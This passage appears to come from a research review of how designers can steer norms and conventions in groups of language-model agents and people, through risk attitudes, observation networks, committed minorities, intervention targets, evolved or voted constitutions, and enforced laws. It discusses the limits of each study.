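| 0 (neutral) | 2.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 (slightly risk-seeking) | 3.1 | 48% |
| 0.5 (risk-seeking) | 3.8 | 31% |

Mohammadi and colleagues prove that each game of this kind has a single cut-off for β. A large enough group selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium when β is above the cut-off, and the maximin equilibrium, whose action has the best worst-case payoff, when β is below it. In the G and B game, the cut-off is about 0.16 if agents err at a constant rate. The same pattern holds under the logit rule, though the cut-off may differ. With constant errors, it also holds in games with more than two options, so adding a useless option can't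 stop sufficiently risk-seeking agents from selecting G.

The agents' attitude to risk doesn't affect the long-run result if the same equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and maximin. This was true in the earlier model of ratings based on quality and agreement. If G has the higher quality, G-players get more than B-players both when everyone agrees and when nobody does. If the raters wrongly think B is better, B has both advantages, and making the agents more willing to take risks will not move them to G.

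The effect also shrinks when each agent's score is the average of many independent ratings, because averaging removes most of the risk. With *n* raters, an agent with attitude β behaves as if its attitude were β/*n*. In the G and B game, an agent with a β of 0.5 needs 31 per cent of the others to play G if one rater scores it, but 57 per cent if ten do. Multiplying every rating by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten.

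Even risk-seeking agents may take far too long to leave B. With a β of 0.5, a group of 100 in which everyone follows B needs about a third of its members to err at once before it can leave. Making agents more risk-seeking therefore helps most before a group has settled, when it determines which starting splits lead to G.

These results are mathematical, but some evidence suggests that attitudes to risk also matter in practice. Mohammadi and colleagues cite experiments in which risk-seeking learning agents coordinated more often on the higher-paying outcome. In the blue and green experiment, Andreoni and colleagues found that people who tolerated more risk were more likely to switch before the group had tipped, as were people who disliked conforming. Most of those who switched first would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout, so they were not simply better at judging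 their own interests.

### Choosing what agents observe

A designer who can't change what agents earn may still be able to decide what they see. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, ten copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B played six games of 20 rounds each. The agents couldn't send messages. By default, each saw only its own history and an anonymous summary of the last round, such as how many agents had gone to the bar in one game.

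The researchers then added links that let one agent see another's past actions but not its payoffs. Ten agents can have up to 90 such links. The whole study included 1,080 games.

| Game | What each agent decides | Group's total with no links | Group's total with all 90 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Take a safe 10 points, or pay 8 to try an unknown option worth 24 | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Guessing a sum | Pick a number so that the group's total hits a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
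| Stag hunt | Hunt a stag, which needs all ten agents, or a hare | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Public goods | Keep up to 20 tokens, or pay them into a shared fund | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Public goods with a threshold | The same, but the fund pays nothing until it holds 800 tokens | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Crowded bar | Stay at home, or go to a bar that is unpleasant if seven or more agents go | 192 | 125 |

(Later rounds count for slightly less in the totals. In the guessing game, a total closer to zero is better.)

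In the first three games, the choices that attract an individual agent are broadly good for the group, and more observation helped or made no clear difference. In the other three, agents can gain at the others' expense, and more observation hurt. Each token contributed to the public goods fund returns half a token to the contributor and five tokens to the group in total. Judging from the totals, agents contributed about 13 of their 20 tokens per round when they saw nobody else's contributions, and about 6 when they saw everyone's.

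The researchers think that observation spreads whatever the group is already doing, and their records of individual decisions support this. In five games, agents moved towards the past actions of those they observed, but in the crowded bar they moved away from those actions.

The effect wasn't always steady. In the threshold game, the total fell to 3,057 with about 40 links, recovered to 3,572 with 55 to 70, and dropped to its lowest value with all 90. Seeing others may have both spread free-riding and helped agents coordinate to reach the threshold. A designer who tested only a few levels of observation could easily draw the wrong conclusion about its effect.

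The researchers also compared four ways of arranging 40 links. The arrangement made little difference in the first three games. In the other three, the worst arrangement was a "barbell", two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge, which scored 13 to 33 per cent below the best. The researchers attribute this gap to each cluster reinforcing its own bad habits and seeing too little of the rest of the group to correct them.

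This is the reverse of a well-known result in evolutionary game theory, in which clusters protect cooperators. Clustered cooperators earn more than the defectors around them, and successful strategies spread. The language models couldn't see one another's payoffs, so they couldn't copy the most successful agents. Clusters might do less harm if agents could see which neighbours were doing well, although in the fishery experiment that information seemed to encourage overfishing.

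The study used one small, now old model, with 12 runs for each setting. The distinction between helpful and harmful observation is based on only three games of each kind. The stag hunt provides little evidence about escaping a bad convention, because the agents coordinated on the stag under almost any arrangement. The results are better evidence about free-riding than about moving a group from B to G.

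### Adding agents who never switch

A committed minority can change a convention without any change in payoffs. Ashery and colleagues found that the committed share needed to overturn an established name among language models ranged from 2 to 67 per cent. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports a share of about 25 per cent for people.

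Researchers recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face and each person typed a name for it. Both gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Once a group had agreed on a name, confederates working for the researchers began consistently using a different one.

In five groups, confederates made up at most 21 per cent of the members, and all five groups kept their existing name. By the last round, only 6 per cent of the ordinary members in these groups were using the new name. In the other five groups, confederates made up 25 to 31 per cent, and at least 72 per cent of the ordinary members in each group adopted the new name. In one matched pair, the groups differed by a single confederate, and only the group with the extra confederate switched.

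#### Why less than half is enough

If people knew exactly how often others used each name, a minority of 25 per cent would persuade nobody. A minority of that size can succeed because some people happen to meet several of its members in a short time, as in the naming games with language models.

Suppose a committed quarter of a large group always uses the new name. Everyone else uses whichever name was more common in their last twelve meetings, and tosses a coin if there was a tie. At first, about 5 per cent of these ordinary members will have met the new name in at least half of their last twelve meetings. After coin tosses settle the ties, about 3 per cent of ordinary members will use it, which raises its total share from 25 to about 28 per cent. At that higher share, more members meet the new name often enough to adopt it, and this continues until everyone has switched. If only 20 per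 cent of the group is committed, the process stops when the new name's share reaches about 21 per cent.

In simulations by Centola and colleagues, the minority needed to change the convention was just over 10 per cent when agents remembered four meetings, 24.2 per cent when they remembered twelve, and 40 per cent when they remembered a hundred. Participants in their experiments behaved as if they remembered 9 to 13 meetings. Agents with short memories are therefore easier to move to a better convention, but also easier to move away from it.

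Centola and colleagues don't expect the 25 per cent threshold to apply everywhere. Their participants had no reason to care which name won, whereas people are often attached to their existing habits. In the simulations where agents valued the established name twice as much as the new one, a minority could still succeed, but it had to be larger.

#### Unequal payoffs

In the G and B game, it takes a larger committed minority to move a group from B to G than from G to B. An agent that remembers twelve meetings plays G only if at least eight of its partners played G, because seven would give an average payoff of 2.9. In a large group, about 38 per cent must be committed to G to move the rest out of all-B, while only about 14 per cent must be committed to B to move the rest out of all-G.

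A flat bonus of 1 for playing G exactly reverses these figures. G is then the better choice when at least five of twelve partners play it. A minority of 14 per cent can therefore establish G, and it takes 38 per cent to restore B. This means a small bonus and a small minority can together establish G when neither could alone. In a training run, the minority could be copies of a model whose behaviour the designer has fixed.

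### Whom should an intervention target?

Designers may prefer to persuade existing members instead of adding new ones. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020), in *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions*, show that starting with those who are easiest to persuade is probably the worst choice if the aim is for others to follow. Their main example is female genital cutting, which many families continue partly because they worry that their daughters will otherwise be unable to marry.

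In their model, each family gives up the practice once enough others have, but families differ in how many is enough. Suppose there are ten families, and they will stop once 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 9 others have stopped, respectively. A campaign can persuade two of them to stop regardless of what the others do.

- If it persuades the two most willing families, nobody else follows, because the next family is waiting for three.
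- If it persuades the families waiting for three and seven, five others follow, making seven in all.
- If it persuades the two most resistant families, everyone else follows.

The most willing families would have followed others anyway, so a campaign that persuades them first is left with only the families who are harder to persuade. Yet Efferson and colleagues note that programmes against female genital cutting have often worked with the people and communities most open to change.

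The most resistant families may not listen to a campaign that targets them. In a field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities, the people most in favour of cutting were the least likely to change their minds. People also tend to mix with others who share their views, so a campaign aimed at one end of the range of opinion may never reach the other. When Efferson and colleagues added this tendency to their simulations, choosing families at random worked best overall, because it usually placed a few converts in every part of the population. Random choice also doesn't require knowing who is resistant.

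The choice of target matters little when most people strongly prefer the harmful practice, because few will follow whoever stops first, or when most are already willing to stop, because many will follow anyway. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) warns that models in which everyone has the same preferences make tipping look too easy. Copies of a single language model fit that assumption better than people do, so the choice of target probably matters more in groups that mix different models.

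An intervention can also strengthen the practice it is meant to end. In 1956, a council of male leaders in the Meru district of Kenya banned female genital cutting. Many people saw the council as a tool of the colonial government. Over the next three years, thousands defied the ban, and some girls cut one another with razor blades. Efferson and colleagues think the defiance was partly a way to assert a cultural identity against outsiders. In their simulations, linking a practice to group identity usually prevented change from spreading, and one group could keep the practice to stay different from the other. The G and B game doesn't include such a motive, and it is unclear whether AI agents have anything like it.

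### The same methods can spread a bad norm

These methods can work whether or not G is good. If G means keeping prices high, making the sellers less cautious would help them reach it at their customers' expense. A bonus for matching high prices or a few sellers who never cut theirs would also help them reach it.

When interests conflict within a group, the same methods can help one side against the other. Mohammadi and colleagues simulated two populations of 100 agents. One convention gave each agent in the first population a payoff of 7 and each agent in the second a payoff of 5. The other convention gave them 4 and 6, respectively. As they made the first population more risk-seeking, more runs ended in the convention it preferred.

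Committed minorities can promote bad norms as well as good ones. Centola and colleagues point out that governments and organisations can plant people in online communities to change what others say and believe. They cite research on China's "50 Cent Party", which reportedly steers social media discussions towards national pride and away from complaints. In the G and B game, a minority needs only 14 per cent of the group to establish the worse norm, compared with 38 per cent for the better one.

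A designer therefore has to decide which norm is better before choosing how to promote it. The agents' payoffs aren't enough to decide this if they don't account for everyone the norm affects.

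## Can an outside measure of welfare or a vote among agents choose good norms?

A designer can compare norms by scoring whole groups. In the G and B game, all-G scores higher than all-B, so the designer will pick G however high its tipping share is. The agents could also hold a binding vote. If G won, everyone would switch at once, so no agent would bear the loss from switching alone, and each has a reason to vote for G.

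Both methods are less reliable when interests conflict. In the contract game between poor and rich agents, a designer who adds up the payoffs will choose the equal contract (3 + 3) over the unequal one (1 + 4). The designer would choose the unequal contract if it paid the rich agent 6 instead of 4. A majority vote selects the norm that the larger group prefers.

### Searching for a constitution

In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to write a constitution for six agents running on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The agents live on a 6-by-6 grid in two teams of three, and each team gathers materials for a building project. Each turn, an agent can take one action, such as moving, gathering or depositing materials, sending a message, attacking or stealing. Every ten turns, the program removes the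 agent that has deposited the least, so at most two are left after 40 turns.

The search rates each constitution by a stability score:

score = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

Productivity is the average completed share of the two projects, and survival is the share of agents left at the end. Conflict is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at 1. A negative total counts as zero.

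The search began with a hostile constitution that told agents to sabotage their opponents and hoard materials. It then repeated these steps for up to 30 iterations:

1. A language model reads a constitution and its results, and writes a new version.
2. Six agents play the game twice under the new rules.
3. The program keeps the new version if it outscores similar ones.

Three populations of constitutions developed separately, and every five iterations the program copied the best ones from each population to the next.

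| Constitution | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| "Helpful, harmless, honest" | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 in one attempt | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The program always removes four of the six agents, so the highest possible score is 0.6 and the last three constitutions have equal survival. Those three differ almost entirely in productivity.

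The first of the seven evolved rules is "Deposit needed resources immediately". Agents told to be helpful, harmless and honest spent 62 per cent of their actions on messages and gifts, while agents under the evolved rules spent 0.9 per cent. An agent can do only one thing per turn, so it does no work on a turn when it sends a message.

The comparison with Claude's rules is less fair than it looks. Kumar and colleagues say that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print describes the game without giving the score, whereas the search received scores throughout. The published description of the game also can't be complete. With one agent removed every ten turns, the agents have at most 180 turns in total, and an agent can gather at most one unit per turn. The two projects need 300 units, so 91 per cent productivity would be impossible by that description. The constitutions may still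 rank in the right order, since the agents presumably played the same game under each.

A search can get stuck on a poor result, as a group can. Three searches that each used a single population ended with scores of 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536. In the worst of them, about 65 per cent of agents' actions were communication. Two searches that each used three populations ended with scores of 0.530 and 0.577.

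### Evolved rules against voted rules

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared evolved constitutions with ones that agents wrote and voted on themselves. The voting groups started with no rules. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two changes, and a simple majority decided whether to adopt them. Other groups never had a constitution.

The researchers ran each method ten times in each of three games. The first was the grid world, extended to 80 turns. In the second, a public goods game, each agent receives 10 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally. In the third, agents trade goods to meet private goals.

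| Game | No constitution | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

The evolved rules clearly won in the first two games, but in trading the differences were no larger than chance would produce. A good trade depends on what each side privately wants, so a general rule adds little to judging each offer separately.

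All the groups had six agents running on one model, and the forced removals make the games unusual. In the public goods game, the program removes the poorest agent every ten rounds. An agent that contributes all 10 tokens ends the round 10 tokens behind one that contributes nothing, so contributing puts it at risk of removal. Groups without that threat might write different rules or need less help from a search.

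### When contributing destroys value

The evolved public goods constitution begins with "Always contribute 10 tokens each round." At a multiplier of 1.5, this rule benefits the group, because agents get 15 tokens each if they all contribute everything and 10 each if they all contribute nothing. Niranjani and colleagues then lowered the multiplier without changing the evolved rules and ran another 90 games, bringing the total to 180.

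| Multiplier | Tokens per agent each round if all contribute everything | No constitution | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

When the multiplier is 0.75, agents following the evolved rules lose a quarter of their tokens every round, and their constitution falls from best to worst. The voting agents knew the multiplier and could write rules to suit it.

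The evolved rules' score barely changes even though the agents' income halves, because of how the researchers measure productivity. They divide the agents' average wealth by what an agent would earn from 40 rounds in which everyone contributed everything, and that benchmark falls with the multiplier. Agents who always contribute therefore have a productivity of 0.75 at any multiplier. It is below 1 only because removals leave them 180 of a possible 240 turns. Their score is always 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.475, so a designer who watched only the score would not notice the fall in income.

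In the middle row, the multiplier is 1, so contributing only moves tokens from one agent to another and every group should score 0.475. Groups without a constitution scored 0.422, so about 13 per cent of their wealth disappeared. Under the published rules, only punishment can destroy tokens at this multiplier, but the researchers recorded no punishment in any run. Part of the constitution's advantage may therefore come from preventing a loss that the study doesn't explain.

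### What the score leaves out

When a search selects the norm, the designer's score replaces the group's own learning. The search can reach a norm that the group would never have found by itself, but nothing in the search protects what the score omits.

Kumar and colleagues' score contains no term for honesty. The "helpful, harmless, honest" constitution includes an instruction to communicate truthfully, but the seven evolved rules do not. The evolved rule against attacking other agents includes the reason "Minimizing conflict protects score." The researchers also count a society as failed if all its survivors belong to one team, but their formula ignores which team survivors are on, so a failed society could still get a high score.

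A designer can also easily leave out people outside the group. Suppose a designer applied the same formula to petrol stations, counting their earnings as productivity and price wars as conflict. Stations that all kept their prices high could score 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, the maximum when nobody is removed. The search would then select a price-fixing agreement, because the formula ignores customers.

### Why didn't the agents vote for punishment?

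The evolved public goods constitution also contains the rule "Punish low contributors with 1 token (max 1 per round)." Each token spent this way takes 3 from the target. In 30 runs across the three games, no voting group adopted a rule under which agents would pay to punish one another. In 29 of those runs, the groups adopted other penalties, such as an automatic deduction for contributing too little, but the program did not carry these out.

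Niranjani and colleagues think that a self-governing group is reluctant to penalise its own members. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a study of language models in public goods games, notes that each agent may also prefer to leave punishing to others because punishing lowers its own payoff. Still, people sometimes choose groups with sanctions. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) cites an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which participants chose to move to such groups.

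The comparison also favoured the search. Its prompt included the score formula and stated that keeping one's tokens is best for the individual, while full contribution is best for the group. The voting agents never saw the formula and voted without debate. In the ten trading runs, they had no action designed for punishment.

Punishment may not explain the evolved rules' success either. Their score of about 0.475 is what agents get if they contribute everything and never punish. The threat of punishment may have kept the agents contributing, or they may simply have followed the first rule.

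### Would the norm survive without the instruction?

A rule in a prompt can produce regular behaviour even if agents would do better to break it. In the public goods game with six agents and a multiplier of 1.5, an agent that keeps its 10 tokens receives 2.5 fewer from the pool, so it gains 7.5. If the other five each spend a token to punish it, it loses 15, or 3 per punisher. Three punishers would therefore be enough to make contributing worthwhile.

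At a multiplier of 0.75, an agent gains 8.75 by keeping its tokens, and three punishers are still enough to deter this. The same threat could therefore keep the wasteful rule in place, as punishment can with almost any behaviour. But an agent saves a token by not punishing, and no rule penalises it for that, so the threat might not be credible without the prompt.

Language models may also respond to punishment differently from people. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), players could contribute up to 20 tokens per round. The option to punish raised people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, but lowered those of language-model agents by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

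Anagnou and Salge distinguish stakes that last only while some text is in the prompt from tendencies trained into the weights. To find out which supports a norm, researchers could let a group of agents settle on one under a constitution, then delete the constitution from every prompt. In half the runs, they would also remove the agents' ability to punish.

- If the behaviour stops in both sets of runs, the agents were probably just following instructions.
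- If it continues only where they can punish one another, the group is maintaining it as a norm.
- If it continues in both, it may come from habit or from the model's training.

Agents in these studies remember up to 25 messages, which may include promises to contribute. The test must therefore run until those messages have dropped out of memory, or use new agents that never saw the rules. Neither Kumar and colleagues nor Niranjani and colleagues report such a test.

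In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), agents played ten rounds of an investment game, then made one last decision with no future rounds to consider. The study found no evidence that they had internalised cooperation. GPT-4.1 went back to investing very little, while Gemini 2.5 stayed generous.

### Votes on laws that the program enforces

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) removed the problem of unenforced rules. Five agents share a fishery and write laws as short computer programs. A checker tests each proposal and shows voters a preview of its effects. If a majority approves the law, the program enforces it. Rehm used eight models from four companies, so the results depend less on any one model.

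When fish were plentiful, 30 of 40 groups with this power lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 21 of 40 groups without it. The difference isn't statistically significant after correction for Rehm's six comparisons, so it could be due to chance.

In the harshest version, the lake eventually supplies 28 fish per round. Each agent needs 7, so there is enough for only four agents. Only one of the 40 self-governing groups lasted without starvation. Agents often proposed laws to remove members, but when the preview showed who would be removed, only 1.6 per cent of these proposals passed.

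Rehm then took one removal law and varied when it would take effect. It passed 8 per cent of the time if the preview named an agent to be removed at once, and 55 per cent if the removal would happen in a later crisis. Showing voters the full code did not eliminate this difference. In another test, with fish scarce, agents approved their own removal 34 per cent of the time. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent.

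A vote among such agents is therefore weak evidence of what they collectively prefer, because whoever writes the ballot can change the result. It is also unclear whether the agents should have approved more removals, because giving groups a reserve of 100 units worked better than relying on removal alone. With the reserve, 11 of 40 groups lasted without starvation, and ten of those kept all five members.

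### Asking people instead

Human votes are a standard that doesn't come from the agents. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a system to divide a shared fund in ways people would vote for. Groups of four played an investment game in which one player often started each round with more money than the rest. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, then trained the system to win the imitators' votes. They then tested the system on new groups of people.

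The system's rule won 66 per cent of votes against equal shares, 61 per cent against shares in proportion to contributions, and 54.5 per cent against a rule under which payouts depended on the fraction of their money players had contributed. Payouts under the system's rule also depended on that fraction, but players who contributed less than about half of their money got almost nothing back. People supported a rule that penalised free riders, while the voting language models had not managed to write an enforceable one.

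The choice of simulated voters mattered. The researchers trained another version on players that maximised their own earnings. It favoured the three poorer players so heavily that the richer one stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. In a direct comparison, 57 per cent of people preferred the version trained on imitations of human behaviour.

People sometimes vote for a rule that produces lower total earnings. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained a system to maximise players' total earnings from a shared pool. Players earned more in total under this system than under a simple rule that the researchers had based on an earlier version of it, but the simple rule shared the money more equally, and players preferred it. They had read an explanation of how the simple rule worked but knew only the trained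 system's aim, so some may have voted for the simple rule because they could understand it.

In the review *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) warn that a majority can vote against the legitimate interests of a minority, and that the designer still chooses whose votes to collect. They also note that models trained to imitate people may fail to predict a shift between equilibria, such as the jump in telephone use once enough people own a telephone. Moving a group from B to G is such a shift, so models that imitate voters may be least reliable when a designer wants to replace an established norm.

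### Searching first and amending later

Niranjani and colleagues suggest combining their two methods, but they haven't tested this. A search would write the first constitution, and the agents would amend it as conditions changed. The combination should help when the multiplier falls to 0.75, because repealing the full-contribution rule would raise everyone's income from 7.5 to 10 tokens per round. At a multiplier of 1.5, amendments might do harm, because agents who have never voted to punish one another might replace a workable punishment with a deduction that nobody enforces.

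*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a more general argument for revision. It works out when endlessly optimising an incomplete objective makes a person arbitrarily badly off, and shows that the result can improve if that person updates the objective over time. In Niranjani and colleagues' proposal, the agents would amend the rules instead, and agents that profit from high prices would have no reason to add a rule that protects customers.
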